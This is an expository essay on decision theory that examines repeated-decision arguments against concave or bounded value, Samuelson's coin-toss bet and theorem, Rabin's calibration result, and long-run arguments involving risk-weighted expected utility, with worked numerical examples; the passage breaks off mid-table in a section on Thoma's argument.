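# Repeated-decision arguments against non-linear value

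## What does the argument claim?

Repeated-decision arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. They concern how the value of a good depends on its amount. On one view, saving a thousandth life matters exactly as much as saving the first. On another, each further life, happy year or flourishing planet adds less than the one before, and perhaps the total value has an upper limit.

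Repeated-decision arguments are directed against the view that value is non-linear. They start from a case in which many separate decision-makers share the same preferences, know nothing of each other and all face the same offer. Suppose that, by those preferences, accepting the offer looks good for each decision on its own, but the combined result of everyone accepting looks bad. The preferences then seem inconsistent, and some people conclude that value must grow in strict proportion to the amount of good.

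That conclusion matters because proportional value leads to some alarming gambles. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by another tenth of a percent. Anyone who values years in proportion to their number accepts every swap. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas think that perhaps the most natural reason to stop earlier is that the value of extra years has an upper limit. The repeated-decision argument, if it succeeds, rules out such a limit.

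### Value, utility and risk

An *instance* is one of several separate deciders with the same preferences and evidence, such as a copy of an agent or a like-minded agent on a distant planet. Wei Dai's online post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* gives a clear example. A hundred copies of a simulated world start from the same deterministic code and data, never communicate, and run identically until the end of the universe. A person in one copy therefore makes the same decisions as their counterparts in the other ninety-nine. A *trade* is an offer to give up one thing for another, either for certain or as a gamble.

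A *value function* assigns a number to each total outcome according to how good it is. The textbook chapter *Separability* uses the term for an agent's basic goals, apart from anything the agent believes, so the function does not depend on probabilities. Value is *linear* in lives if each further life adds the same amount, however many people are already safe. It is *concave* if each further life adds less than the last. For example, if value is 10 times the square root of the number of lives, the first life adds 10, the second about 4.1 and the hundredth about 0.5.

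Value is *bounded* if the total can never pass some limit. The square root is concave but unbounded, since enough lives will take it past any number. A function such as 100n/(n + 9) is bounded. The first life is again worth 10, but no number of lives is worth as much as 100.

The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With the square-root function as the utility, four lives score 20, so an even chance of saving four lives or none scores 10, the same as saving one life for certain. One life is therefore the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the decider finds exactly as good, even though the gamble saves two lives on average. In the standard account for money, which *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013) sets out, an agent with a concave utility function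 always prefers a gamble's average payoff for certain to the gamble and so counts as risk-averse, while an agent with a linear one maximises the average payoff.

Non-linear value and dislike of risk need not be the same thing. Someone may hold that every life adds exactly as much value as every other and still dislike a wide spread of possible results. That person's value function is linear, and the non-linearity appears only in how they evaluate risky options. Someone else may value lives non-linearly, holding that the hundredth adds less than the first even when the outcome is certain.

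Dai's post shows how hard it can be to distinguish diminishing value from risk aversion. He would rather keep one of the hundred copies for certain than take a 1% chance of keeping them all, although the average number of survivors is one either way. He explains that extra identical copies add little value. One commenter attributed the same preference to risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risk with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so citing risk aversion doesn't settle whether extra copies add less value.

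Philosophers also disagree about whether "how much better" has any meaning apart from choices among gambles. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish the view that there are independent facts about how much better one outcome is than another, from which expected value is computed, from the view that the theory of expected value itself gives "how much better" its meaning. They attribute the second view to the philosopher John Broome, among others. On that view, disliking risk about lives is hard to distinguish from valuing lives non-linearly. Sure trades involve no risk, so if a preference causes problems in them, the value function is the source of those problems.

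### The premises

Let some number of instances, none aware of the others, each have the same trade on offer. The argument then has three premises:

1. Instances with the same preferences and the same evidence choose alike.
2. What isolated instances do should not affect the choice. Each instance should decide as it would if it were the only one.
3. The same value function that ranks the result of one trade also ranks the total result of all of them.

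Suppose that one trade is better than none. Premise 2 implies that an instance should accept the trade, since the other instances are irrelevant to its choice. Premise 1 implies that they all accept. Under premise 3, the same value function must also rank the whole collection of trades against every instance refusing. If the collection ranks lower, the preference is inconsistent according to the argument, because one trade ranks above none but many trades together rank below none, even though accepting one and accepting many are equivalent for such deciders.

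A value function can give a positive number to one trade and a negative number to a hundred without contradiction, just as a person can enjoy one glass of wine and hate to drink forty. The charge of inconsistency therefore depends on a further assumption, not stated in the three premises, that a sound preference cannot lead everyone who follows it correctly to a result it ranks below the one they would get if they all refused. Many people will find this plausible, but it is a claim about what preferences are for and does not follow from logic alone.

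### A worked case

Let each trade save one life for certain, at the price of something worth 3. The price is the same for every trade, and lives have the square-root value described above. If n instances trade, the total value is

10√n − 3n.

| Instances that trade | Value of lives saved | Cost | Total | Change from the last trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3 | +7.0 | +7.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 6 | +8.1 | +1.1 |
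| 3 | 17.3 | 9 | +8.3 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 12 | +8.0 | −0.3 |
| 11 | 33.2 | 33 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| 12 | 34.6 | 36 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 300 | −200.0 | −2.5 |

An instance that reasons as premise 2 requires considers only the first row and accepts for a gain of 7. If a hundred instances do this, the total is −200, which is worse by their own value function than the zero they would get by all refusing. The total is highest when exactly three instances trade, but a hundred identical reasoners can't bring that about by all doing the same thing, so the relevant comparison is between everyone trading and no one trading. Universal trading is better than universal refusal with eleven instances or fewer, though only barely at eleven, and worse with twelve or more.

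Clark and Pummer, following the philosopher Larry Temkin, discuss a familiar kind of collective failure in which each person produces the best outcome he or she individually can, but the group produces a worse one. The case of the hundred instances looks similar, but here each instance makes the world worse by trading. Given that the other ninety-nine trade, the last life adds 0.5 and the trade gives up 3. Each instance goes wrong because it calculates as if the other ninety-nine did not exist, as premise 2 requires.

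### Why linear value escapes

If each life has a constant value of 10, instead of a value set by the square root, one trade is worth 7, a hundred are worth 700, and n are worth 7n. If each life has a constant value of 2, one trade is worth −1 and a hundred are worth −100. The total has the same sign however many trades there are, so whatever is right for one trade is right for all of them together.

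The converse also holds. Write G(n) for the value of saving n lives, and suppose each trade saves one life and gives up value c. One trade is worth making if G(1) is greater than c. All n together are worth making if G(n) is greater than nc, which means the average value of a life, G(n)/n, is greater than c. When the average is less than the value of the first life, any c between the two produces the conflict. For a hundred lives and the square-root function, the average is 1 and the first life is worth 10, so any c between 1 and 10 produces it, including the 3 used in the example. A value function that rises ever more steeply produces the opposite conflict. If n lives are worth n² and c is 3, a single trade is not worth making (1 − 3 = −2), but ten together would gain 70 (100 − 30). A value function avoids both conflicts for every c and n only if the average always equals the value of the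 first life, so that G(n) = n × G(1). The same reasoning applies to trades of any size, so a value function that always rises with the amount of good avoids the conflicts for all of them only if it is a straight line.

One questionable feature of this proof is that the loss per trade stays at 3 however many trades are made, so the thing given up already has linear value. If it lost value with quantity as lives do, so that the loss from n trades was 3√n, the total would be 7√n. That is positive for every n, so no conflict arises even though nothing in the formula is linear. Sure trades therefore show that the two sides of a trade must scale together, but linear value for lives follows only if something else already has linear value.

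Premise 2 can be read strictly or loosely. Read strictly, it means that the worth of saving a life never depends on how many lives other instances save. The hundredth life then adds as much as the first, which is the definition of linear value. On this reading, premises 2 and 3 rule out the square root before the argument considers whether the instances choose alike, and a defender of non-linear value can fairly object that the argument assumes its conclusion. Read loosely, premise 2 means only that an instance that can neither observe nor influence the others should ignore them when it deliberates. This is easier to accept but proves less, because the results elsewhere may still affect the worth of a life here, even if the instance cannot find out what they are.

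### Where the replies part company

One objection to premise 1 is that like-minded deciders need not all act the same way, because they could all follow one policy that leaves the act to chance. If each of a hundred instances trades with probability 3%, about three will trade, which is close to the ideal number. Another objection is that one instance's decision does not cause the others' decisions, so no instance should choose for the group.

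A defender of non-linear value is more likely to dispute premise 2. If a life is worth less where many are already safe, then the lives that others save are part of the *background* (everything of value that the decider cannot affect), and the background matters. An instance that knows it has ninety-nine counterparts who reason as it does should refuse the trade. One that does not know how many there are must work with probabilities over the possible numbers. This reply makes what one should do at home depend on facts about remote places. Beckstead and Thomas press that kind of objection in an argument that Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls "strange dependence on space and time". Not everyone finds the dependence strange. In the discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, one reader asked what would follow if somebody else were safely running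 another fifty copies of the same world, and thought that gambling with the first hundred would then look more reasonable.

Premise 3 fails for anyone who does not care about the total. If each instance applies the square root only to the lives it saves itself, each scores +7, whatever the other ninety-nine do. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* makes the corresponding distinction for risk, between aversion to bad states of the world and aversion to one's own actions doing no good or doing harm.

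Keeping a separate account for each instance is a problem because splitting up the work can raise the total score. Four instances that save one life each score 40 in total, while a single instance that saves fifteen lives scores 38.7, so four lives saved by separate instances count for more than fifteen saved by one.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, object more generally to preferences of this type. On their account, benevolence is a wish that the world be better. A wish that *I* make the difference gives each person a separate aim, and if people are also averse to risk in the difference they make, they can collectively defeat the cause they all mean to serve. Greaves and colleagues do not call such preferences wrong, since morality may include more than benevolence. Their objection still limits what denying premise 3 can achieve. Denying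 the premise removes the inconsistency by giving up the idea that the instances share a goal, but most people who hold that lives have diminishing value are making a claim about how good the world is.

### Gambles and memory

So far the trades have had certain outcomes, and a decider with a concave value function accepts one trade but refuses many. With gambles, the pattern is often reversed. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, considers a choice between $400 for sure and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If the utility of x dollars is the natural logarithm of 1 + x, the sure payment has a utility of 5.99 and the gamble an expected utility of only 3.45. But six sure payments, $2,400 in all, have a utility of 7.78, and six independent gambles have an expected utility of 7.81. The decider therefore refuses one gamble but accepts six, because good and bad luck tend to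 cancel out over several tosses and the gambles' higher average payout outweighs the remaining risk. If a single coin toss settled all the gambles, luck would not cancel out, and the decider would refuse a hundred gambles just as they refuse one.

Megiddo goes further and infers, too strongly, that any decision maker must come to prefer the gambles once there are enough of them. A decision maker with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a gamble stays the same when a fixed sum is added to every outcome, will refuse a package of any size if they refuse the single bet. So whether a concave function ranks a repeated gamble differently from a single one depends on the function's shape. With sure trades at a constant price, however, a strictly concave function always leads to difficulty at some price.

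Both kinds of conflict also depend on who is deciding. If one agent is offered the hundred life-saving trades one after another and remembers its earlier choices, it accepts the first for a gain of 7, the second for 1.1 and the third for 0.2, then stops with the best total available. Megiddo describes this with a conditional utility: the worth of a second reward, given the first, is the utility of both together minus the utility of the first. In the money example, a decider who has just won $1,000 values a further $400 at 0.336 and a further gamble at about 0.347, and so takes the gamble, which it would have declined without the earlier win. With linear utility, earlier rewards don't affect the value of later ones, so the agent can treat each round as if it were the only one.

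An agent with a memory can reach −200 only through *narrow bracketing*, which means deciding each problem by itself without adding up the results. It has a record of its earlier trades but fails to use it. The isolated instance has no such record, so the same total is much weaker evidence that it made a mistake. Paul Samuelson's bet, which a colleague refused to take once but offered to take a hundred times, involves one decider who knows exactly how many rounds are coming.

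## Does refusing one bet commit you to refusing a hundred?

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if he was right and losing $100 if he was wrong. One "distinguished scholar" refused, saying that he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but he offered to play if Samuelson promised him a hundred such bets. He explained that one toss was not enough for the law of averages to work in his favour, but that over a hundred tosses he was virtually sure to come out ahead.

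One bet has an average gain of $50 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of $150. If the tosses are independent, the average gain grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. A hundred bets therefore have an average gain of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. With k wins the total is 300k − 10,000 dollars, so the colleague loses money only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of a loss at about 1 in 2,300 and quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's opinion that no sane person would reject the package.

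Samuelson disagreed. His colleague claimed to maximise expected utility, and Samuelson thought that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses one such bet should, under a certain condition, refuse a hundred.

### The theorem and its proof

Samuelson's theorem applies to someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth within some range. That person must also refuse any sequence of independent bets of the same kind that can't take their wealth outside the range. Samuelson assumed that the bettor commits to all the tosses in advance.

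The theorem applies to the colleague only if he would refuse the bet at every wealth he could reach along the way. Before the last toss, he could be anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer than when he started.

Samuelson's own sketch of the proof begins with the first toss. Accepting two tosses, he argued, amounts to the unwise decision to accept one plus an open decision about another. The philosopher Lara Buchak objects, in a passage that Stefánsson quotes, that nobody can fully describe the act of taking a bet without knowing which choices will follow it. Someone who foresees the whole sequence might accept the first toss because of the later ones. Stefánsson avoids the problem by starting from the end:

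1. Suppose that 99 coins have landed and left the colleague with some particular wealth. The last toss is independent of the others, so it still offers an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. By assumption he would rather not have it.
2. The same is true for every result that the first 99 tosses could produce. Averaging over those results, the package of 100 bets has a lower expected utility than the package of 99.
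3. The same comparison puts 99 bets below 98, 98 below 97, and so on down to one bet below none.
4. Expected utilities are numbers, so the comparisons form a single chain, and 100 bets rank below none.

Nothing in the averaging requires that the colleague could really stop after 99 tosses. Each step compares two packages, both fixed in advance.

For a decider with constant absolute risk aversion, the utility of a gain of x dollars is −e^(−ax), where a higher a means more caution. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same number, so the decider fully meets the condition. The decider refuses Samuelson's bet only if a is above about 0.0048 per dollar. With a = 0.005, the certainty equivalent of one bet is −$1.65, so the decider would pay up to $1.65 to avoid it. The certainty equivalent of a hundred bets is exactly a hundred times as large, or −$165.

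A package with an average gain of $5,000 can be worth less than nothing because of outcomes that almost never happen. A loss of exactly $4,600 has a chance of about 1 in 41 billion, but if the decider's present position has a utility of −1, that loss has a utility of about −9.7 billion. Losses of roughly this size contribute most of the expected disutility. The theorem is correct for such a decider, but few people care about money in this way.

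### Why a total is riskier than an average

The law of large numbers describes the average result per bet. Over a hundred tosses, the average gain per toss has a standard deviation of only $15, and more tosses would shrink it further. But the colleague would receive the total, whose spread grows with each toss. Samuelson thought the colleague had confused the two and should have asked for a hundred bets each a hundredth of the size.

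| Offer | Average gain | Standard deviation | Worst result | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, win $200 or lose $100 | $50 | $150 | −$100 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 bets, win $200 or lose $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$10,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 100 bets, win $2 or lose $1 | $50 | $15 | −$100 | 1 in 2,300 |

Splitting the bet removes most of the risk without changing the average. The exponential decider who would pay $165 to avoid a hundred full-size bets values a hundred small ones at $49.44, almost their average. Any smooth utility function is close to a straight line over small enough amounts, so an expected utility maximiser will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough.

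Samuelson drew the same contrast for insurance. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the range of its possible losses, but spreading the same ships among more owners makes each owner safer. When a hundred instances each take a full-size gamble on lives, their outcomes add up. Anyone who cares about the total number of lives therefore faces the wider range of outcomes, even if each instance contributed little to it.

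The colleague also reasoned that he would almost certainly come out ahead over the hundred tosses. Samuelson considered this reasoning as a general rule, that one should always choose the option more likely to leave one better off. Someone following it would take the hundred tosses, but would also take a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would or could accept.

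Worse, the rule can rank options in a cycle. Suppose X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. X beats Y and Y beats Z, but Z beats X, because Z gives the better result unless X brings its small gain and Z brings its small loss. If X and Z are independent, the probability of that is little more than a quarter.

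People seem to judge repeated gambles partly in this way. *Investment decisions and time horizon* reports an experiment in which business students stated certainty equivalents for gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times. The students committed Samuelson's fallacy even though they correctly saw that the spread of the total grows with the number of plays. Their judgements of risk followed their estimates of the chance of a loss and had little to do with their estimates of the spread.

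A bad reason for accepting the hundred bets doesn't make accepting them a mistake. If Samuelson's condition fails, an expected utility maximiser may have a good reason to refuse one bet and accept a hundred.

### When the condition fails

Samuelson warned in a footnote against extending his theorem too far. A long sequence of tosses may be worth taking if single tosses become acceptable at higher incomes and losses at lower incomes do not carry an infinite penalty.

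Suppose the colleague gives each dollar above his present wealth a value of 1 and each dollar below it a value of 2.5. His utility function is then concave, with a kink at his present wealth. One bet has an expected utility of ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets give him a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. Their expected utility is 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so he accepts them. The expected utility of a hundred bets is just under 5,000.

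His choices are consistent with expected utility theory. He refuses a single bet only when his wealth is within about $33 of the kink, and after one toss he is either $200 above it or $100 below it. In either case he would accept another bet, so the chain of comparisons in Samuelson's proof does not hold for him.

Samuelson knew about such kinks and called them a quibble. His bet grew out of a remark by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, who defined a coward as someone who won't bet at two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side. Samuelson noted that a person with a kink at exactly his present wealth could refuse even a tiny bet without being a coward in this sense, but that Ulam could give him a dollar to move him off the kink and then test his courage. In the example above, a gift of $34 would be enough.

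Smooth utility functions can also make a long sequence acceptable. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, concluded that refusing a single good bet but accepting a sequence of them is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, describes two competing effects. The probability of ending with a loss falls exponentially as the number of bets grows, but the disutility of a loss may grow exponentially with its size. If the disutility grows slowly enough, the decider accepts a sufficiently long sequence.

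How slowly the disutility of losses must grow depends on the bet. For Samuelson's bet, the critical rate is again about 0.0048 per dollar, the same rate that separates deciders with exponential utility who accept the bet from those who refuse it. If the disutility of losses stays below some exponential curve with a lower rate, the decider will accept a long enough sequence of bets, whether or not they would accept a single toss.

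For gains, Hammarlid's condition requires only that the decider prefer some attainable total to their present position. Someone whose value has an upper limit can therefore meet it, and can refuse one bet but accept many. If the colleague's utility function has a ceiling of 1,000, for example, one bet still scores −25 and a hundred bets score about 998.

### Whether ordinary risk aversion works this way

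Whether Ross's phrase "quite usual" is accurate depends on what one assumes about very large losses. Hellwig (1995), in *The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles*, gives a sufficient condition for an expected utility maximiser to prefer the compound with the higher average gain once there are enough bets. The condition is that the decider's absolute risk aversion approaches zero as wealth becomes very large or very negative. But the usual assumption about money is that people grow more cautious as they get poorer (decreasing absolute risk aversion).

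Under that assumption, Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds the opposite of the colleague's pattern. In one of his examples, wealth W has a utility of −1/W. A person needs at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once, $435 to accept it twice and $1,103 to accept it eleven times. Someone with $420 would therefore take one bet but refuse two. The second bet adds as much to the average gain as the first but makes a larger loss possible, which is especially bad for someone with so little money.

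Whelan's general proof relies on an approximation that is accurate for small bets. For larger bets, he calculates the answers for a standard family of utility functions, excluding any package that could reduce wealth to zero or below. Ross and Hellwig, by contrast, allow wealth to go negative. Their results are about deciders who can survive any loss, so whether a package is acceptable depends on the disutility of deep debt. In the functions that Whelan mainly uses, disutility becomes infinite as wealth approaches zero, so no chance of gain could justify a risk of ruin. Results about money can't establish which assumption suits lives or happy years better, because that is a question about value.

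Megiddo's decider, who refused one gamble and accepted six, is not a counterexample to Whelan, even though logarithmic utility also has decreasing absolute risk aversion. Megiddo's decider receives a sure payment for every gamble refused, and so can take more risk when there are six, whereas Samuelson's colleague gets nothing for refusing.

An option to stop would also change the result. Whelan cites Christian Gollier's finding that people with decreasing absolute risk aversion will accept bets in a sequence they can stop at any point, even if they would refuse the same bets alone. They can continue after wins and stop after losses. But the colleague wanted all hundred bets, and his appeal to the law of large numbers would make little sense if he planned to stop early.

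### Giving up expected utility

Samuelson's proof needs expected utility theory as well as a condition on wealth. Chew and Epstein (1988), in *The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles*, show that more general theories of preference allow a risk-averse person to accept many bets, as the colleague would, even if they would refuse a single one at every wealth level.

Stefánsson points out that such a person rejects the second step of the proof, which moves from "whatever the first 99 coins do, he would rather not add another bet" to "he would rather not add another bet". This step relies on event-wise dominance, the principle that if one option is better than another given each of several events, and one of those events must occur, then that option is better overall. But an event such as "the first 99 coins gave 50 wins" leaves the hundredth coin open, and in every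 complete outcome where that coin wins, he ends up richer with the larger package.

Stefánsson illustrates the problem with a hundred-ticket lottery. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing on the rest. Option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and nothing on the rest. If a cautious person learns that the winning ticket is among the first 34, she may choose B and its certain $2,400. If it is among the other 66, the options are equally good. Event-wise dominance then requires her to prefer B before she learns anything. But at that point she has about a two-thirds chance of getting nothing whichever option she chooses, and she may think the larger prize is worth one more chance in a hundred of getting nothing.

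Many people share her preferences, and philosophers disagree about whether they are rational. Stefánsson concludes only that if you think such caution can be rational, you already have a reason to reject event-wise dominance, so Samuelson's proof can't show you that risk aversion is irrational. A defender of expected utility will reply that the principle is worth keeping. It fails in risk-weighted theories, which give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes.

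### Rabin's calibration theorem

The condition in Samuelson's theorem also has consequences for larger bets. If a person with concave utility would refuse the bet to win $200 or lose $100 at every level of wealth, their next $200 must be worth less to them than the last $100 they own. An average dollar of the next $200 is therefore worth less than half as much as an average dollar of the last $100. Because this holds at every level of wealth, the value of a further dollar falls by more than half with every $300 they gain. If they became $3,000 richer, they would value a further dollar less than a thousandth as much.

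Suppose the last $100 they own is worth 1 unit of value. The next $200 is then worth less than 1, the $100 after that less than ½, the following $200 less than ½, the next $100 less than ¼, and so on. The whole series adds up to less than 3, so no prize can be worth 3 units. But losing $300 means losing at least 3 units, since the last $100 is worth 1 and the $200 before it is worth at least 2. This person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $300 or winning any sum, however large.

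The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind in 2000, known as a calibration theorem because it uses a person's attitude to small bets to work out their attitude to large ones. Collins gives one of its best-known examples in an online guide to behavioural economics. A person who always refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, whatever their wealth, must also refuse an even chance of winning $1 billion or losing $1,000. Rabin concluded that the diminishing value of money does not explain why people refuse small bets.

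People do refuse favorable bets. Collins describes an experiment in which 71% of a bank's wealthy clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Losing $500 makes almost no difference to the value of such a fortune.

Whelan reaches a similar view of Samuelson's colleague without assuming he would refuse at every wealth level. In the standard family of utility functions, a single number sets the curvature, and Whelan cites studies suggesting that it is about 1 for most people. Someone with $10,001 would need a value above 48 to refuse the single bet but below 8.5 to accept the hundred, so no value fits both choices. Whelan thinks the refusal is stranger than the counter-offer, and that loss aversion probably explains the refusal.

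Loss aversion means giving more weight to losses than to gains, measured from one's current position. It resembles the kinked function above, except that the kink moves with that position. A person who resets the kink after every toss and considers one toss at a time, which is called narrow bracketing, will refuse the bet every time. The same person will accept if they consider all hundred tosses together. Because their answer depends on how they group the tosses, no fixed value function over total outcomes describes it.

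Critics disagree about how much of expected utility theory Rabin's result damages. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter 2006) reports a reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who hold that the problem affects utility defined on total wealth but not utility defined on income. That reply may work for a theory of how people behave, but it helps less for someone who cares about the total amount of good, because it values changes separately from the total they add to. Abandoning expected utility may not avoid the problem either, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general theories that do without it.

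The arithmetic is the same for lives. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of saving two more lives or losing one, however many people are already safe, and explains this by saying that lives have diminishing value. By the calculation above, they must also refuse an even chance of saving any number of lives or losing three. Someone who thinks value is concave would do better to say that the curve is nearly straight over a few lives and give some other reason for refusing the small gamble.

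### What this means for concave value

A decider with the exponential utility function refuses Samuelson's bet whether it is offered once or a hundred times. A decider with the kinked function refuses a single bet but accepts a series of a hundred, while Whelan's decider with $420 accepts a single bet but refuses a series of two. All three have concave utility functions and follow expected utility theory without contradiction.

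If a sound value function always had to treat one gamble and many alike, only linear and exponential functions would qualify. Hammarlid reports a result by Ross that only these functions reject the same gambles at all wealth levels. Other functions can satisfy Samuelson's condition for a particular bet, but whether they reject some other bet will depend on wealth. Consistency across gambles therefore does not single out linear value, and ruling out the exponential requires the sure trades at a constant price.

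It is also unclear why someone who refuses one toss should have to refuse a hundred. One toss carries an even chance of losing $100, while a hundred tosses carry a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall and a tiny chance of losing $10,000. The possible totals and their probabilities differ, so someone with a concave value function can consistently refuse the single toss and accept the hundred.

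The colleague would accept only if he was promised all hundred tosses, and separate deciders who cannot coordinate have nobody to make them that promise.

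## Does a long run of choices favour linear value?

An agent with a long life can expect to make thousands of risky choices about savings, journeys, jobs and donations, and it can plan for them together. Some philosophers conclude that such an agent has little reason to be cautious. They argue that, over a long enough run, always taking the option with the highest average result will almost certainly produce a larger total than choosing cautiously, so anyone who cares about the total should choose as if value were linear.

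### The law of large numbers

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* describes a choice between two uses of a $50 donation. It can pay for surgery that is certain to cure one person of blindness, or for lobbying that has a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases and otherwise achieves nothing. The lobbying prevents 1.01 cases on average, but many people would prefer the sure cure. Now suppose the same choice comes up many times, with independent results.

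1. Let d be the gamble's average advantage over the safe option and s its standard deviation. After n choices, someone who always gambles is ahead by dn on average, and the spread of that lead is s√n.
2. The lead grows faster than its spread, so the chance that the gambler is behind shrinks towards zero.
3. More cures are better than fewer, so an agent who foresees the whole run should gamble every time.

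The necessary length of the run depends on the ratio of s to d. For Samuelson's bet the ratio is 3, and a hundred tosses are more than enough. In the charity case d is 0.01 and s is about 10, so the ratio is about 1,000. After 10,000 choices, the gambler has barely better than an even chance of having cured more people. The average lead reaches two standard deviations only after about four million choices, or about 11,000 years at one donation a day.

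The blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* extends the argument to a series of different decisions, under three further conditions. The results must be independent, or nearly so. No single decision may have stakes large enough to outweigh the rest. The choices an agent faces later must not depend on how its earlier ones turned out.

The post illustrates the last condition with a gambler who starts with £1 and may stake everything on each toss of a fair coin, getting back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Each such bet raises the gambler's average wealth by half. After ten bets the average is £57.67, but the chance of having any money left is 1 in 1,024.

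Even where all the conditions hold, the argument only concerns how to act. Someone with a bounded value function also prefers more cures to fewer, so the third step applies to them too. They can take every favourable bet in a long series and still hold that the thousandth cure adds less value than the first.

### Armstrong's argument from aggregation

Expected utility theory usually rests on an axiom called independence. If you prefer lottery A to lottery B, then you should also prefer a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. Many critics of the theory reject this axiom. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, tries to recover most of the theory without it, by considering all of an agent's lotteries together. He fixes a utility function in advance, measures every lottery in its units, and replaces independence with two conditions:

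- For any fraction ε, however small, there is a δ such that a lottery with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ is better than (1 − ε)μ for certain. A narrow enough gamble is almost as good as its average.
- A lottery with a positive mean μ is never better than μ for certain.

Suppose the agent will meet n independent lotteries, each with a mean of β and a standard deviation below K. The full package has a mean of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. Once n exceeds (K/βδ)², the package's spread is small enough relative to its mean to meet the first condition, so the package is better than receiving (1 − ε)nβ for certain. If the agent refused more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the accepted ones would have a combined mean below that sum, and by the second condition they would be worse than receiving it. The agent must therefore accept almost all of the lotteries. For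 Samuelson's bet, with δ at one tenth, this takes about 900 bets.

The proof is sound, but the first condition is stronger than it looks, because the same δ has to work for every μ. This excludes bounded value functions. Take the bounded function from the first section, 100n/(n + 9), and a lottery that saves a million lives with probability 0.999 and otherwise none. The lottery's standard deviation is only 3% of its mean. Its expected value is 99.90, while saving half a million lives for certain is worth 99.998, so a decider with this function prefers the sure half million. A smaller risk of saving nobody would lead to the same preference once the numbers were large enough. Deciders with constant absolute risk aversion can fail the condition too. The decider in the last section who would pay $165 to avoid a hundred of Samuelson's bets would pay about $16,500 to avoid 10,000 of them, although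 the 10,000 bets together have a mean of $500,000 and a standard deviation of only $15,000.

Armstrong's theorem is therefore no reason for someone with bounded value to give it up. It does apply to people who count every life equally and merely dislike risk, and who might otherwise turn down good bets one at a time.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out a theory for people of this kind in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). An agent who follows it ranks the possible outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much:

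REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent weights improvements by less than their probability, for example by using r(p) = p².

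Samuelson's bet has a worst outcome of −$100 and a 50% chance of doing $300 better. For an agent with this risk function and utility linear in dollars, its REU is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the agent refuses.

The square of a probability is the chance that two independent plays both succeed, so an agent with the squared risk function in effect values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two independent plays. With Samuelson's bet, the worse of two plays is a win one time in four and a loss three times in four, which again averages −$25.

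Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains why Buchak allows such weights. If an agent is choosing means to its ends, any improvement in a possible outcome must count in a gamble's favour, but Buchak sees no reason why it must count in exact proportion to its probability. Her theory thus formally distinguishes non-linear value from dislike of risk.

### Thoma's argument

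Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this caution largely disappears once the agent considers its whole life. She begins with the answers of Samuelson's colleague, which Buchak's theory seems to fit very well. The table gives the results for the squared risk function and linear utility.

| Number of bets | Average gain | REU | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
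| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.6 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.5 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $491,500 | $49.2 |

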